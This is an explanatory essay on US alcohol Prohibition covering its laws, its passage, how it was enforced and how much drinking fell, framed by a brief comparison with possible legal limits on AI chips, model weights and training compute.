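# United States Alcohol Prohibition as a Case of Rules Lacking Consent, and What It Implies for Limits on AI

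## What did Prohibition forbid, and what does it mean for a rule to lack consent?

Prohibition was the nationwide ban on the alcohol trade in the United States from January 1920 to December 1933. The Eighteenth Amendment imposed it, the Volstead Act defined its terms and set the penalties, and the Twenty-First Amendment ended it. The Eighteenth is the only constitutional amendment ever repealed. Contemporaries called Prohibition's supporters drys and its opponents wets. The drys won by large majorities under the Constitution's rules, but a great many people kept making, selling and drinking liquor. This history matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some legal limits governments could place on AI would also bind large groups of people who object to them.

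### What the ban covered

The first section of the Eighteenth Amendment, printed in the Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022), banned the manufacture, sale, transportation, import and export of "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. The second section gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. The amendment didn't define "intoxicating" or set a penalty. Congress did both in October 1919 in the *National Prohibition Act* (1919), soon known as the Volstead Act after Andrew Volstead, the Minnesota congressman who introduced it.

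The Volstead Act classified any drink with at least 0.5 percent alcohol by volume as intoxicating. Ordinary beer has eight or ten times that, so the definition covered beer and light wine as well as whiskey and gin. It was also stricter than the War Department's limit for soldiers during the First World War, which was 1.4 percent according to the Federal Judicial Center's timeline *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*. A brewer sued over the wartime part of the Act, arguing that Congress could not ban beer too weak to make anyone drunk, and lost 5–4 in January 1920. Justice Louis Brandeis deferred to Congress's judgment that a ban would work only if it covered every drink containing alcohol.

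Drinking and buying alcohol stayed legal, though the question of buying took ten years to reach the Supreme Court. *United States v. Farrar* (1930) arose when federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged an ordinary buyer, the first such case under the Act. Justice George Sutherland rejected the charge. He guessed that lawmakers had traditionally spared buyers so that they could testify freely against sellers. Farrar's lawyers also said that the Senate had voted 62 to 4 against adding the word "purchase" to the amendment.

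The Act banned customers from keeping bootleg liquor at home, and a householder had to prove that his liquor was lawfully his. But the Act barred search warrants for a private home unless someone was selling liquor there or using part of the home for business. In practice, sellers risked prosecution far more than customers did.

Congress also left several lawful sources of alcohol. Households could keep what they had owned before the ban and serve it to family and guests. People who could afford to had stocked up, and in November 1920 the Supreme Court let them store lawfully acquired liquor in commercial warehouses too, as The Morning Oregonian's *Liquor Is Permitted Outside of Homes* (1920) reported the next day. States could be stricter. Georgia outlawed even liquor that a man had lawfully bought for his own home, and the Supreme Court upheld the seizure and destruction of such stock in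 *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925).

Doctors with a permit could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days. Rabbis, priests and ministers could obtain sacramental wine, and factories could make and use industrial alcohol. Dealers in medicinal and industrial alcohol had to hold permits, keep records and label their products, because legal alcohol could be diverted to buyers who could not lawfully have it.

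The Act's oddest exemption covered "nonintoxicating" cider and fruit juice made at home purely for use there, in any quantity. If "nonintoxicating" meant under 0.5 percent alcohol, the clause had no effect, since drinks that weak were already legal. In *United States v. Hill*, the trial of a Baltimore congressman who had made wine and cider at home, the federal judge, Soper (1924), therefore ruled that prosecutors had to prove that homemade juice was intoxicating in fact. Homemade wine that could make people drunk remained illegal.

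An appeals court took the same view a year later in the case of a farmer with a barrel of wild cherry and elderberry juice. In *Isner v. United States*, Webb (1925), who had sat in the House when the Act passed, recalled that the Senate added the clause after speeches about grandmothers becoming criminals for making blackberry wine. Time magazine said farmers got the clause in return for supporting Prohibition. On either account, Congress saw that a group would not accept the full ban and wrote an exception for it.

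| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 18, 1917 | Congress proposes the Eighteenth Amendment to the states |
| January 16, 1919 | Nebraska becomes the thirty-sixth of 48 states to ratify, which is enough |
| October 28, 1919 | The Volstead Act becomes law over President Woodrow Wilson's veto |
| January 17, 1920 | The ban takes effect |
| March 2, 1929 | Congress sharply raises the maximum penalties |
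| February 1933 | Both houses of Congress vote for repeal |
| December 5, 1933 | Utah becomes the thirty-sixth state to ratify the Twenty-First Amendment, and the ban ends |

Prohibition began less abruptly than the table suggests. A wartime law had banned the sale of liquor for drinking since mid-1919, so by the night of January 16, 1920, most places had little public drinking left to stop.

### Four things that can come apart

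Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts predicted in 1917 that Americans would widely disobey the ban and that the federal government would be unable to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023) recounts a similar argument from opponents in the House, who said the country would be trying to punish as crimes things that majorities in many states and towns supported. The amendment passed despite these warnings. Understanding them requires separating four ideas that people tend to confuse.

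A rule is legal if the right body enacted it by the proper procedure. A city council that lawfully sets a limit of 20 miles an hour on a wide, empty road has made a legal rule, even if nearly every driver ignores it. People comply with a rule when they follow it, for whatever reason. A tram passenger who thinks the fare is unjust, but pays because an inspector boards at every stop, is complying.

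Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people ought to obey it. Someone can hold that belief and still break the rule, like a driver who approves of speed limits but speeds when late. Consent here means that the people a rule binds, and those whom the authorities ask to help enforce it, willingly accept it as binding. A rule can have consent without legality. No law requires people to queue at a bus stop, yet they join at the back and object when someone doesn't.

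Legitimacy and consent are the most similar of these ideas, but a person can believe a rule is legitimate without having the willingness to help that consent requires. A bartender may believe that the legislature has every right to set a drinking age and that bars should observe it, and still never ask a regular's nineteen-year-old son for proof of age.

A person can consent to a rule without having voted for it or liking it. A smoker who opposed a restaurant smoking ban, but now steps outside and expects other smokers to do the same, has consented to it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft and two other conservatives on the Supreme Court of the 1920s were in roughly this position. According to the Federal Judicial Center, they backed enforcement of Prohibition because they saw mass disobedience as a threat to the legal order, not because they favored the policy.

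Prohibition was legally secure. New Jersey and Rhode Island sued to block the amendment, but in June 1920 the Supreme Court upheld both it and the Volstead Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 6* (2023), the justices read "concurrent power" to mean that federal law could operate inside a state without that state's approval. The federal government therefore did not legally need the states' consent, but the ruling did not settle whether it could police the country without their help.

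A rule can also lose its legal force in a day, but it rarely loses consent that quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 7* (2023) notes that courts had to dismiss every pending Volstead Act prosecution when repeal came, though presumably few Americans changed their minds about beer between December 4 and December 6, 1933.

### When people break a rule

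A government whose rule lacks consent can still try to get compliance through deterrence, which is obedience produced by the expected penalty. The usual way of putting it is that a person breaks a rule when

gain from breaking it > probability of punishment × size of the punishment.

If a year of selling whiskey earns a man $40 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $500 fine, the expected penalty is $50, so he loses money on average. If the chance drops to one in twenty, the expected penalty is $25 and he makes money on average. This is a simplification, since people act on the risk they imagine, and many follow rules because they think they should, even when they could profit by breaking them.

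That last habit is the first place where consent matters. The more people accept a rule, the fewer want to break it, and the fewer cases the police and courts must handle. When there are many cases, the courts start to take shortcuts in handling them. The commission that President Herbert Hoover had set up to study enforcement reported that by fiscal year 1930, guilty pleas accounted for more than eight-ninths of convictions in liquor cases. Hoover's attorney general complained that judges were clearing their dockets by accepting such pleas wholesale and punishing lightly, and that the deterrent effect was gone.

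The likelihood of punishment also depends on consent, because the state rarely punishes anyone without help. A neighbor has to report the still, a policeman has to act on the report, and a jury has to convict. The Baltimore congressman, John Philip Hill, had wine that tested at up to about 11.6 percent alcohol, the strength of an ordinary table wine. The judge told the jurors to decide whether it was intoxicating in the everyday sense, and said that any quantity would be enough for a conviction. Time's *Prohibition* reported that they argued for 17 hours, with two holding out for a guilty verdict, and then acquitted him. A juror could honestly have found that Hill's 2.7 percent cider was not intoxicating, but it is hard to see how all twelve honestly found that of the wine.

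One verdict is weak evidence about juries in general, but the jurors' refusal in this case influenced enforcement policy. Amos Woodcock, who later ran federal Prohibition enforcement, cited the verdict when he announced, in remarks that Time printed, that his agents would give little attention to home winemaking.

The third place is the size of the punishment. The original Act allowed a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison for a first offense of making or selling liquor. That fine was about two-thirds of a median family's yearly income, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Prohibition Act (1919)*. In 1929, with enforcement lagging, Congress made first offenses felonies and raised the maximum to $10,000 and five years. Judges applied the new penalties strictly, which drew criticism even from some supporters of Prohibition. In January 1931, Congress lowered the maximum for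 small violations, such as selling a gallon or less, to $500 or six months.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how the three interact in an imaginary town of 1,000 adults, where anyone who sells liquor for a year gains $40.

| | Rule accepted | Rule resented | Rule resented, fine raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to sell | 25 | 400 | 400 |
| Chance that a neighbor reports a seller | 50% | 10% | 10% |
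| Chance that police pursue the report | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a jury convicts | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Overall chance of punishment | 32% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Fine | $500 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Expected penalty | $160 | $10 | $10 |

Where people accept the rule, the expected penalty is four times the gain, and even the 25 who are tempted don't sell. Where people resent it, the same fine carries an expected penalty of only $10, and all 400 sell. Raising the fine to $2,500 would deter them if the chance of losing that money stayed at 2 percent, because the expected penalty would be $50, more than the $40 gain. But if jurors find $2,500 outrageous for a few bottles and convict a fifth as often, the expected penalty falls back to $10.

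A large number of sellers can lower the chance of punishment further. In the middle column, 400 sellers lead to 40 reports, 20 trials and 8 convictions. If the court only has time for 10 trials a year, the chance of punishment halves again, from 2 percent to 1 percent, even though nobody's attitude has changed.

None of this proves that Prohibition failed for lack of consent, since a rule can also fail because it is easy to break or because the police are few and poorly paid.

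### The AI side of the comparison

An AI chip is a processor built for the heavy parallel calculation that large AI models need. Analysts often count these chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Developers use the chips for a training run, the computation that produces a model. The result is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can copy as a file. If the developer lets anyone download and run the weights, the model is called open-weight. A government could restrict who may buy the chips or who may publish the weights, or it could impose a training-compute cap, a legal limit on the number of calculations in one training run. It could do any of these by proper procedure and over the objections of large groups, such as chip buyers, companies racing to train the next model, or the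 many people who already run open-weight models on their own machines. This is why the restrictions can be compared with Prohibition, but they need separate treatment because they differ in how many people could break them and how easily. A farmer who could make a rough wine from wild cherries in a barrel could not make an AI chip, but he could copy a file of weights more easily than he could make the wine.

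## How did a ban that so many people opposed enter the Constitution?

Neither major party endorsed the Eighteenth Amendment before it passed (Ley and Clayton, *Constitutional Choices*, 2018). One lobby, the Anti-Saloon League, did most of the campaigning. Its leaders used a minority of committed voters to win large majorities of legislators, first in the towns and states and then in Congress. They were also lucky that a new federal income tax and then the First World War removed two large obstacles. Prohibition's supporters won by the rules, but their victories are better evidence of how legislators behaved under pressure than of how many Americans were willing to give up beer.

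### A small bloc in close elections

Reformers in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893. The Prohibition Party had been running candidates for president since 1872. Its best result was 2.4 percent of the vote, but elections were close. In 1884, the party won 1.5 percent, while Grover Cleveland won the popular vote by about half a percentage point. The party's voters could have decided the outcome if they had been willing to back whichever major candidate offered them more.

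The Anti-Saloon League organized voters around the single issue of liquor. It ran no candidates of its own. It backed politicians who would vote against liquor, regardless of their party, their other opinions or whether they drank. It told its supporters whom to elect, reaching many of them through Protestant churches.

García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, attributes the drys' early success to close elections. They were not a majority at first, but Republicans and Democrats were often so evenly matched that the temperance vote could swing a local election. In a district where 5,100 people usually vote Republican and 4,900 vote Democratic, for example, 500 of the Republicans might care about liquor above everything else. If a Republican legislator voted wet and those 500 switched to his opponent, he would lose the seat by 800 votes. The other 9,500 voters might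 all dislike the idea of a ban, but if they chose their candidate for his views on tariffs, or out of habit, a wet vote would gain him nothing. His safest course would be to vote dry. In the South, where only the Democrats mattered, the drys used the same tactic in contests within the party.

The League proved the method in Ohio. According to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), a magazine history of the campaign, the League drove from office all seventy state legislators it had targeted for opposing it. Its next target was the Republican governor, Myron Herrick. He thought the League's bill went too far, threatened a veto and worked to have it rewritten, though he did not block it outright. According to the Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, the League first looked for a Republican to run against him and, when that failed, turned to the Democrats, although Ohio was a Republican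 state. Herrick lost in 1905. After that, politicians in other states could see that they might lose office for even partial resistance.

The League had money from John D. Rockefeller and tens of thousands of churches. It employed lawyers, statisticians and publicists, and it owned a publishing house. Opponents could expect floods of telegrams, attacks in the dry press and private investigators looking into their personal lives. Peter Odegard, a political scientist of the time, called this "pressure politics."

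### From dry towns to dry states

The League began where it was strongest, using local option laws, which let the voters of a town or county ban liquor sales there without waiting for the rest of the state. Illinois passed such a law in 1907, and by 1910, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, 40 of its 102 counties were dry. The League expected that someone who had voted to close the saloons in his town could later be persuaded to support a county ban, then a state ban, and finally an amendment.

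Poelmans and Taylor (2022) report in *Adjusting the Lights* that, in seventy years of state records, local option tended to be a substitute for a statewide ban rather than a step toward one. Legislators who opposed prohibition let towns go dry to avoid a ban across the whole state. The spread of dry territory therefore overstates public support for a national ban.

The size of that dry territory is uncertain. García-Jimeno puts the share of counties under some form of prohibition at no more than 15 percent in 1900 and almost 80 percent just before the amendment. Ernest Cherrington, who edited the League's yearbook, counted more than half of all counties as dry by 1906. For both to be right, the share would have to have more than tripled in six years, so the two men probably classified partly dry counties differently.

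The count of states is firmer. In 1906, only Maine, Kansas and North Dakota had statewide bans. Another 26 states passed them between 1914 and 1918, and by 1919, 33 of the 48 states had one. In the 1917 congressional debate, supporters of the amendment said that more than 60 percent of Americans already lived under some kind of prohibition. That figure appears in the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed.

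But many of these dry states closed the saloons and still let residents obtain limited amounts of liquor for themselves. Breweries and distilleries in wet states shipped it in by rail, and Supreme Court rulings kept the dry states from stopping them. A man in a dry state could therefore vote against the saloon and still have whiskey shipped to him. Americans drank about 20 gallons of beer per person a year in 1910–1914, up from 17 a decade earlier, even as more of the country went dry.

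The drys first targeted liquor shipments by rail. In 1913 Congress passed the Webb-Kenyon Act over President William Howard Taft's veto, banning shipments of liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, as does proposing a constitutional amendment in Congress. *Rail Liquor* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) notes that this success emboldened the League. At its convention in Columbus that year, the League announced a campaign for national prohibition through the Constitution, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*.

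The drys had an older reason to want an amendment, which was that ordinary prohibition laws could be repealed or go unenforced. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1850s, and nearly all had repealed them by 1875. In Michigan, a judge who thought the state's law unconstitutional refused to enforce it, and Kalamazoo stayed wet for twenty years. Constitutional protection is most useful to a movement that isn't sure its majority will last. As early as 1856, a New York temperance leader named William Armstrong wanted a state constitutional ban that no court could annul and no legislature could repeal.

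### The votes in Congress and the states

In 1914, a first attempt at a prohibition amendment won a majority in the House but not the required two-thirds. The 1916 elections brought more supporters of prohibition into Congress. On August 1, 1917, the Senate approved the amendment 65 to 20, and on December 17 the House approved a revised version 282 to 128. The Senate accepted the revision the next day, 47 to 8.

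These margins were narrow under the two-thirds rule, although they look overwhelming and later writers have usually described them that way. The amendment had eight votes to spare in the House and eight in the Senate's August vote, so nine members changing sides in either chamber would have stopped it.

The vote also split both parties. In the House, 69 percent of the Democrats who voted and 69 percent of the Republicans supported the amendment. Ley and Clayton attribute this to the parties' religious makeup. Methodists and Baptists tended to be dry, while Catholics, Episcopalians and German Lutherans tended to be wet, and each party needed voters of both kinds. Party leaders could not take a side without losing part of their base. The platforms of one or both parties had repeatedly backed the amendments for an income tax, direct election of senators and votes for women, but not this one.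 President Wilson stayed neutral while it went through Congress.

The parties took no position on prohibition, so members of Congress faced pressure from the Anti-Saloon League individually. The historian David Kyvig, whom Ley and Clayton quote, writes that the League asked legislators to endorse national prohibition in return for its support, whatever their own views. Another historian, Andrew Sinclair, attributes their votes partly to boredom, since they were tired of being badgered. Sending the amendment to the states meant Congress no longer had to deal with the question, and a congressman could tell himself that he was only letting the states decide.

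The states decided quickly. Fifteen legislatures ratified the amendment in 1918, and another 21 had done so by January 16, 1919, reaching the necessary 36. Ten more ratified later, ending with New Jersey in 1922. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island refused.

### Liquor taxes and the war

For decades the federal government could not have afforded a national ban, because taxes on liquor supplied more than a quarter of its revenue, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement. Rhode Island had repealed its own ban in 1863 because it needed the tax money. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, authorized a federal income tax, which gave Congress a way to replace the liquor revenue. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Go Dry?* (2019) points out that the states did not have this alternative, and puts New York's loss at 75 percent of its state revenue. New York's legislature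 ratified Prohibition anyway. The income tax explains how Congress could afford Prohibition, but not why legislators wanted it or thought they had to vote for it.

The First World War gave supporters of Prohibition a patriotic argument for it. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. In May, Congress banned liquor sales to soldiers, and in August a food-control law stopped distillers from using grain to make spirits and let the president limit beer and wine. The Anti-Saloon League asked the public to choose between "Booze or Coal?" and argued that distilling grain took food from the war effort. It also attacked the brewers for their German names. One dry publication said that America had German enemies at home too, and that the worst of them were Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller. People with doubts about Prohibition kept quiet for fear of looking disloyal. The wartime ban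 on all liquor sales, which emptied the bars in 1919, became law ten days after the armistice.

The Humanities article concludes that Prohibition would probably have failed without the war. The dates make this less certain, because the House had already given the amendment a majority in 1914, and in November 1916, five months before the country went to war, voters elected the Congress that passed it. Still, the amendment passed with only eight votes to spare, so the war could have made the difference by changing a few minds. It most likely supplied the last few votes for a measure that already had a majority, and sped its ratification by the states.

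### What the majorities left out

The Wickersham Commission asked how a law that had passed so easily could have so little public support a decade later. Part of its answer was that most of the legislators who ratified the amendment had not been elected on the question of prohibition. This is a fair description of the states that ratified in 1918, since voters had chosen most of those legislators before Congress proposed the amendment. It is less accurate for the 29 states that ratified in January 1919, eight of them after the amendment had already reached the required 36. Voters there had mostly elected their legislatures the previous autumn, when the amendment had been before the country for most of a year, though the war also occupied their attention.

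The commission also said that many legislatures did not represent the whole community, because their districts were out of date. If a farming district of 10,000 people and a city district that has grown to 40,000 each elect one legislator, a farmer's vote counts four times as much as a city-dweller's. Outdated districts favored the drys, who were strongest outside the cities. Nearly two-thirds of the congressmen who voted for the amendment in 1914 lived in towns of fewer than 10,000 people. Woodward-Burns goes further and describes the national ban as contrary to voters' preferences. He may be right, but nobody polled the country in 1917, so his claim is inferred from votes on other things.

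The third complaint was that many men were away in the armed forces when the states ratified. It's harder to say how their absence affected the result. In most states women couldn't vote either, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had brought many of them into the dry movement. An electorate that included both soldiers and women might have supported Prohibition as strongly as the actual one did.

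The commission pointed out that people had supported the amendment for different reasons. Some thought that any drinking was harmful and wanted everyone to stop. Others didn't object to a glass of wine at dinner but had good reasons for wanting to get rid of the saloon. Brewers or wholesalers owned or controlled most saloons and pressed the keepers to sell as much as possible. Saloons stood at factory gates, where men got drunk and spent most of their wages. The liquor business bribed the police and controlled a large bloc of votes. Even in 1931, nearly every group campaigning for repeal agreed that the saloon must not come back.

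As long as the choice was between Prohibition and the saloon, both groups voted dry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of voters want no alcohol at all, 35 percent want the saloons closed but would keep beer and wine at home, and 35 percent want to leave things as they are. Prohibition beats the saloon with 65 percent of the vote. But if the saloons are gone and the choice is between a total ban and regulated beer sales, the ban gets 30 percent. The commission thought something like this had happened. Once the saloons had closed, it wrote, a split between the two groups was immediate and inevitable.

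### The fight over beer

The amendment had helped to hold the two groups together by leaving "intoxicating liquors" undefined. Many people took the phrase to mean spirits such as whiskey and gin, and expected to keep their beer. The drys knew how to write a clearer ban. Michigan's constitutional amendment of 1916 listed vinous, malt, brewed and fermented liquors, which plainly included beer. The Eighteenth Amendment named none of these, and legislators ratified it before anyone had settled whether it covered beer, the country's most popular drink. The Volstead Act set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol nine months after the thirty-sixth state had ratified.

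The 0.5 percent limit had a practical defense. Whether a drink intoxicates depends on who drinks it and how much, so Congress had to draw a somewhat arbitrary line. A higher limit would have been harder to enforce. It would also have given saloonkeepers something lawful to sell, which would have displeased the people who had joined the drys to close the saloons. The commission thought critics of the limit had perhaps not considered these difficulties enough.

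The Volstead Act's alcohol limit offended people whose support the drys needed. It classed some drinks as intoxicating that could not make anyone drunk, and it was much stricter than the 2.75 percent that, according to Humanities, the wartime law had allowed. Its severity made many supporters of Prohibition question what they had agreed to. The Act also affected working men more than the rich, because beer was mainly a working man's drink and stopping its sale was easier than keeping the rich from drinking in their homes and clubs. James J. Walker, a future mayor of New York, said in 1919 that the purpose of Prohibition was "to take a glass of beer away from the workingman" while the rich kept their wine cellars. Immigrants who had just heard the Anti-Saloon League call beer treasonable had a further reason to think the law was aimed at them.

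### Ohio's referendum and the dry reply

Voters had often approved state bans directly. Kansas adopted one in 1880 by 92,302 votes to 84,304, and Iowa's voters approved one in 1882 by 155,436 to 125,677, though the state's supreme court voided it on a technicality. Of the 26 states that went dry between 1914 and 1918, 16 did so by amending their constitutions, which normally requires a popular vote. These referendums are the best evidence that the drys had majorities behind them in much of the country, even if many of those voters were voting for a milder law than the one they eventually got.

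Hardly anyone was able to vote on the federal amendment itself, except in Ohio. The state's legislature ratified it in January 1919, but the state constitution let citizens petition for a referendum on the decision, and opponents did. Ohio was where the Anti-Saloon League had begun, but that November its voters rejected ratification by 479 votes out of about a million. They voted the same day to keep the state's own prohibition, so some Ohioans evidently supported prohibition in their state but opposed adding it to the Constitution.

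The result of Ohio's referendum had no legal effect. In *Hawke v. Smith*, decided in June 1920, the Supreme Court ruled that the US Constitution gives the power to ratify to state legislatures and that a state can't hand it to the voters. The amendment would have stood without Ohio, since 44 other states had ratified it by the time of the referendum. But the vote showed that voters in a large state were divided almost exactly in half on a measure that 46 of 48 legislatures approved.

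Drys replied that no amendment had ever passed by a fuller democratic process, and they had a strong case. State legislatures had ratified every earlier amendment, including the Bill of Rights, and none of those legislatures had held a referendum first or represented everyone equally. Anyone who called the Eighteenth Amendment undemocratic for these reasons would have to say the same of the rest of the Constitution. The country had also argued about liquor for most of a century, and many states had tried a ban themselves before voting to extend it nationwide.

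That is a good defense of the amendment's legality and a fair one of its legitimacy, but it does less to establish consent, which has to come from the losing side too. The Wickersham Commission doubted that the result would have been different with fairer districts and the soldiers at home. But it also thought that the way the amendment passed had left its opponents with a grievance, and that this grievance made the law harder to enforce.

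## How much did people keep drinking, and where did the liquor come from?

Americans drank far less in the first years of Prohibition than they had before the war. Drinking then rose again, and by the late 1920s they were probably consuming 60 to 80 percent as much alcohol as before the war. People who resented the law could buy a drink in almost any town if they had the money. Economists still disagree about how much of the drop the ban caused, partly because bootleggers didn't report their sales and partly because deaths from drinking had started to fall before 1920.

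### Estimating sales that nobody recorded

Liquor tax records show roughly how much people drank before Prohibition, but no comparable records exist for 1920 to 1933. Economists therefore rely on measures of the harm from heavy drinking: deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They work out how these changed with drinking in years that have records of both, then use that relationship to estimate drinking during Prohibition. To use invented numbers, if deaths used to fall by 5 percent whenever drinking fell by 10 percent, and they fell by 20 percent in a Prohibition year, then drinking probably fell by about 40 percent.

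Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used death, mental health and crime statistics to estimate how much people drank. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70 percent of that level. They found that people drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

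The economist Clark Warburton made separate estimates of drinking from the sources of production, death rates and arrests in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932), published while the ban was still in force. According to Mark Thornton, who wrote a history hostile to Prohibition for the Cato Institute in 1991, Warburton found that Americans may have bought 20 percent less alcohol in 1927–1930 than in 1911–1914.

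The table below shows why estimates of how much people kept drinking depend on the statistic used. The death rates come from American Heritage, and the hospital admissions come from Aaron and Musto's *Temperance and Prohibition in America* (1981). Each row is scaled so that its earliest figure equals 100.

| Measure | Before | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis deaths | 100 (1907) | 48 (1920) | 51 at most (1920s) |
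| Alcoholism deaths | 100 (1907) | 22 (1919) | 55 (1927), 34 (1932) |
| Alcoholic psychosis admissions, New York | 100 (1910) | 26 (1920) | 57 (1931) |

Alcoholism deaths and psychosis admissions more than doubled from their low points, while cirrhosis deaths barely changed, probably because cirrhosis usually takes years of heavy drinking to develop. The liver can also partly recover when a drinker stops, and people rarely die of cirrhosis unless they are still drinking. A sudden fall in drinking could therefore cut deaths at once, but a man who started drinking heavily in 1925 might not die of cirrhosis until 1940. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, looked for this difference in timing in data from sixteen countries and found only mild signs of it.

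Alcoholism deaths, by contrast, probably overstate how much people drank during Prohibition. Bootleg liquor was often stronger than the legal kind and sometimes poisonous, so deaths could rise faster than drinking.

Arrests for drunkenness respond quickly to changes in drinking, but they also depend on policing. Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used two surveys of police departments, one by a group that supported Prohibition and one by a group that opposed it. The surveys mostly agreed despite the groups' opposing views, which makes the data more credible. After allowing for taxes, income and the number of young people, the economists found that the ban cut arrests by 20 to 30 percent in 1920–1922 and had roughly no effect in 1923–1925.

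That result could be wrong in either direction. If the police arrested drunks more readily under Prohibition, the count of drunkenness arrests would make the ban look less effective than it was. If they ignored drunks to make the ban look like a success, or booked them for liquor offenses instead, the count would make it look more effective than it was.

The economy may also partly explain the early dip. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* points out that a severe recession hit in 1920 and 1921, and that more people could afford illegal liquor once it ended.

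### How much of the fall did the ban cause?

On average, about 7 Americans in every 100,000 died of cirrhosis each year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron point out that the death rate began to fall slowly in 1908 and more quickly around 1916. By 1919, before the ban began, it had almost reached its low, so the ban can't have caused most of the fall. Many writers have credited the ban with cutting cirrhosis by almost half because they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925, which counts the earlier fall as an effect of the ban.

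State bans don't seem to explain the early fall either. The steepest declines were in states where alcohol stayed legal until 1920, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Dills and Miron suggest other causes, such as the sharp drop in immigration during the 1910s and the influenza epidemic of 1918, which may have killed people who would otherwise have died of liver disease.

To separate the ban from everything else, they fitted an equation to the death rates of each state. In simplified form it is

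cirrhosis rate this year = 0.87 × last year's rate + effect of the ban + effects of taxes, income, age and other influences.

The 0.87 means that most of any change carries over into the next year. About half of it remains after five years (0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5). A rate that had dropped sharply by 1919 would therefore have stayed fairly low for much of the 1920s even without national Prohibition. Dills and Miron used the equation to estimate what the rate would have been without the ban, compared that with the actual rate, and concluded that the ban had cut cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. The estimate varied a good deal depending on which other influences the equation included. One version gave a cut of 31 percent and another a rise of 21 percent.

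The 10 to 20 percent is a fall in cirrhosis, which implies a larger fall in drinking. Dills and Miron's figures imply that a 10 percent fall in drinking reduces cirrhosis by only 4 to 7 percent. A 10 percent fall in cirrhosis could then mean that people drank as little as 14 percent less, and a 20 percent fall could mean that they drank as much as 50 percent less. Nearly every other estimate fits inside that range. Miron (1999), an earlier paper with the same title as the study of arrests, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

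Much of the disagreement is about the years just before 1920. Someone who counts the wartime measures against distilling, brewing and liquor sales as part of Prohibition can credit it with some of the earlier fall in deaths. Dills and Miron doubt that the measures had much effect, since Congress provided no money to enforce them, but don't rule it out.

Aaron and Musto found that Americans drank more beer and spirits in 1910–1914 than ten years earlier, and Dills and Miron saw no decline in drinking until 1918. Thornton's argument that Americans were giving up drink anyway, with consumption per person falling since 1910, therefore looks wrong.

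His comparison with other countries is stronger. Deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis also fell in Denmark, Ireland and Great Britain during the war, and they kept falling there through the 1920s without a ban, while American rates were flat or rising. But these countries restricted alcohol in other ways. In 1916 the British government bought out the whole liquor trade around Carlisle, where large numbers of munitions workers had moved, and cut the number of licensed premises from 203 to 69. The comparison therefore suggests that milder controls may have done as much for public health as a ban, not that controls made no difference.

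### The case that it worked

In *The Real Lessons of Prohibition*, Mark Moore, a Harvard scholar of drug policy, put the fall in drinking at 30 to 50 percent. He was arguing against people who cited Prohibition as a reason to legalize heroin and cocaine. He thought it remarkable that a fairly narrow movement with weak laws could cut the use of such a popular drug by more than a third. His evidence included a 50 percent fall in arrests for drunkenness and disorderly conduct between 1916 and 1922, and a fall in cirrhosis deaths among men from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929.

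The 1911 figure of 29.5 cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 men is probably too high. The rate for men and women combined was about 15 at the time, so the figure would mean that almost no women died of cirrhosis. It may refer to a narrower group, such as older men.

Moore's range and Thornton's lower figure both rest partly on Warburton's work from 1932. Aaron and Musto, whose chapter appeared in a book that Moore co-edited, took the range from the historian Norman Clark. Clark took it from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, who had reexamined Warburton's estimates and a later revision of them. But Thornton chose the end of the 1920s, when drinking had recovered, while the range of 30 to 50 percent seems to describe the dry years as a whole.

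The historian Jack Blocker makes a broader case in a 2006 article, reprinted by Skeptic as *Did Prohibition Really Work?*. He says people forget how thoroughly the ban destroyed an industry. In 1916 the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had no legal ones. The number of distilleries fell by 85 percent, and most of those left made little but industrial alcohol. The saloon, which many supporters of the amendment had most wanted to eliminate, largely disappeared.

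Blocker's best evidence comes from after repeal, when liquor was taxed again and the tax records showed how much was sold. Americans of drinking age drank an average of as much as 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year before Prohibition, and 1.2 gallons just after repeal. The tax records would miss any moonshine people were still buying, and the Depression had left many families with little to spend. But in the prosperous 1950s they still drank only about 2 gallons, and they didn't pass the old peak until the early 1970s. In a 1939 poll, 42 percent of Americans said they didn't drink at all.

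Blocker thinks a large part of the population had grown up with sober habits, or kept them, because of the ban. That is plausible, but most states also adopted strict licensing systems after repeal, and these alone could have held drinking down.

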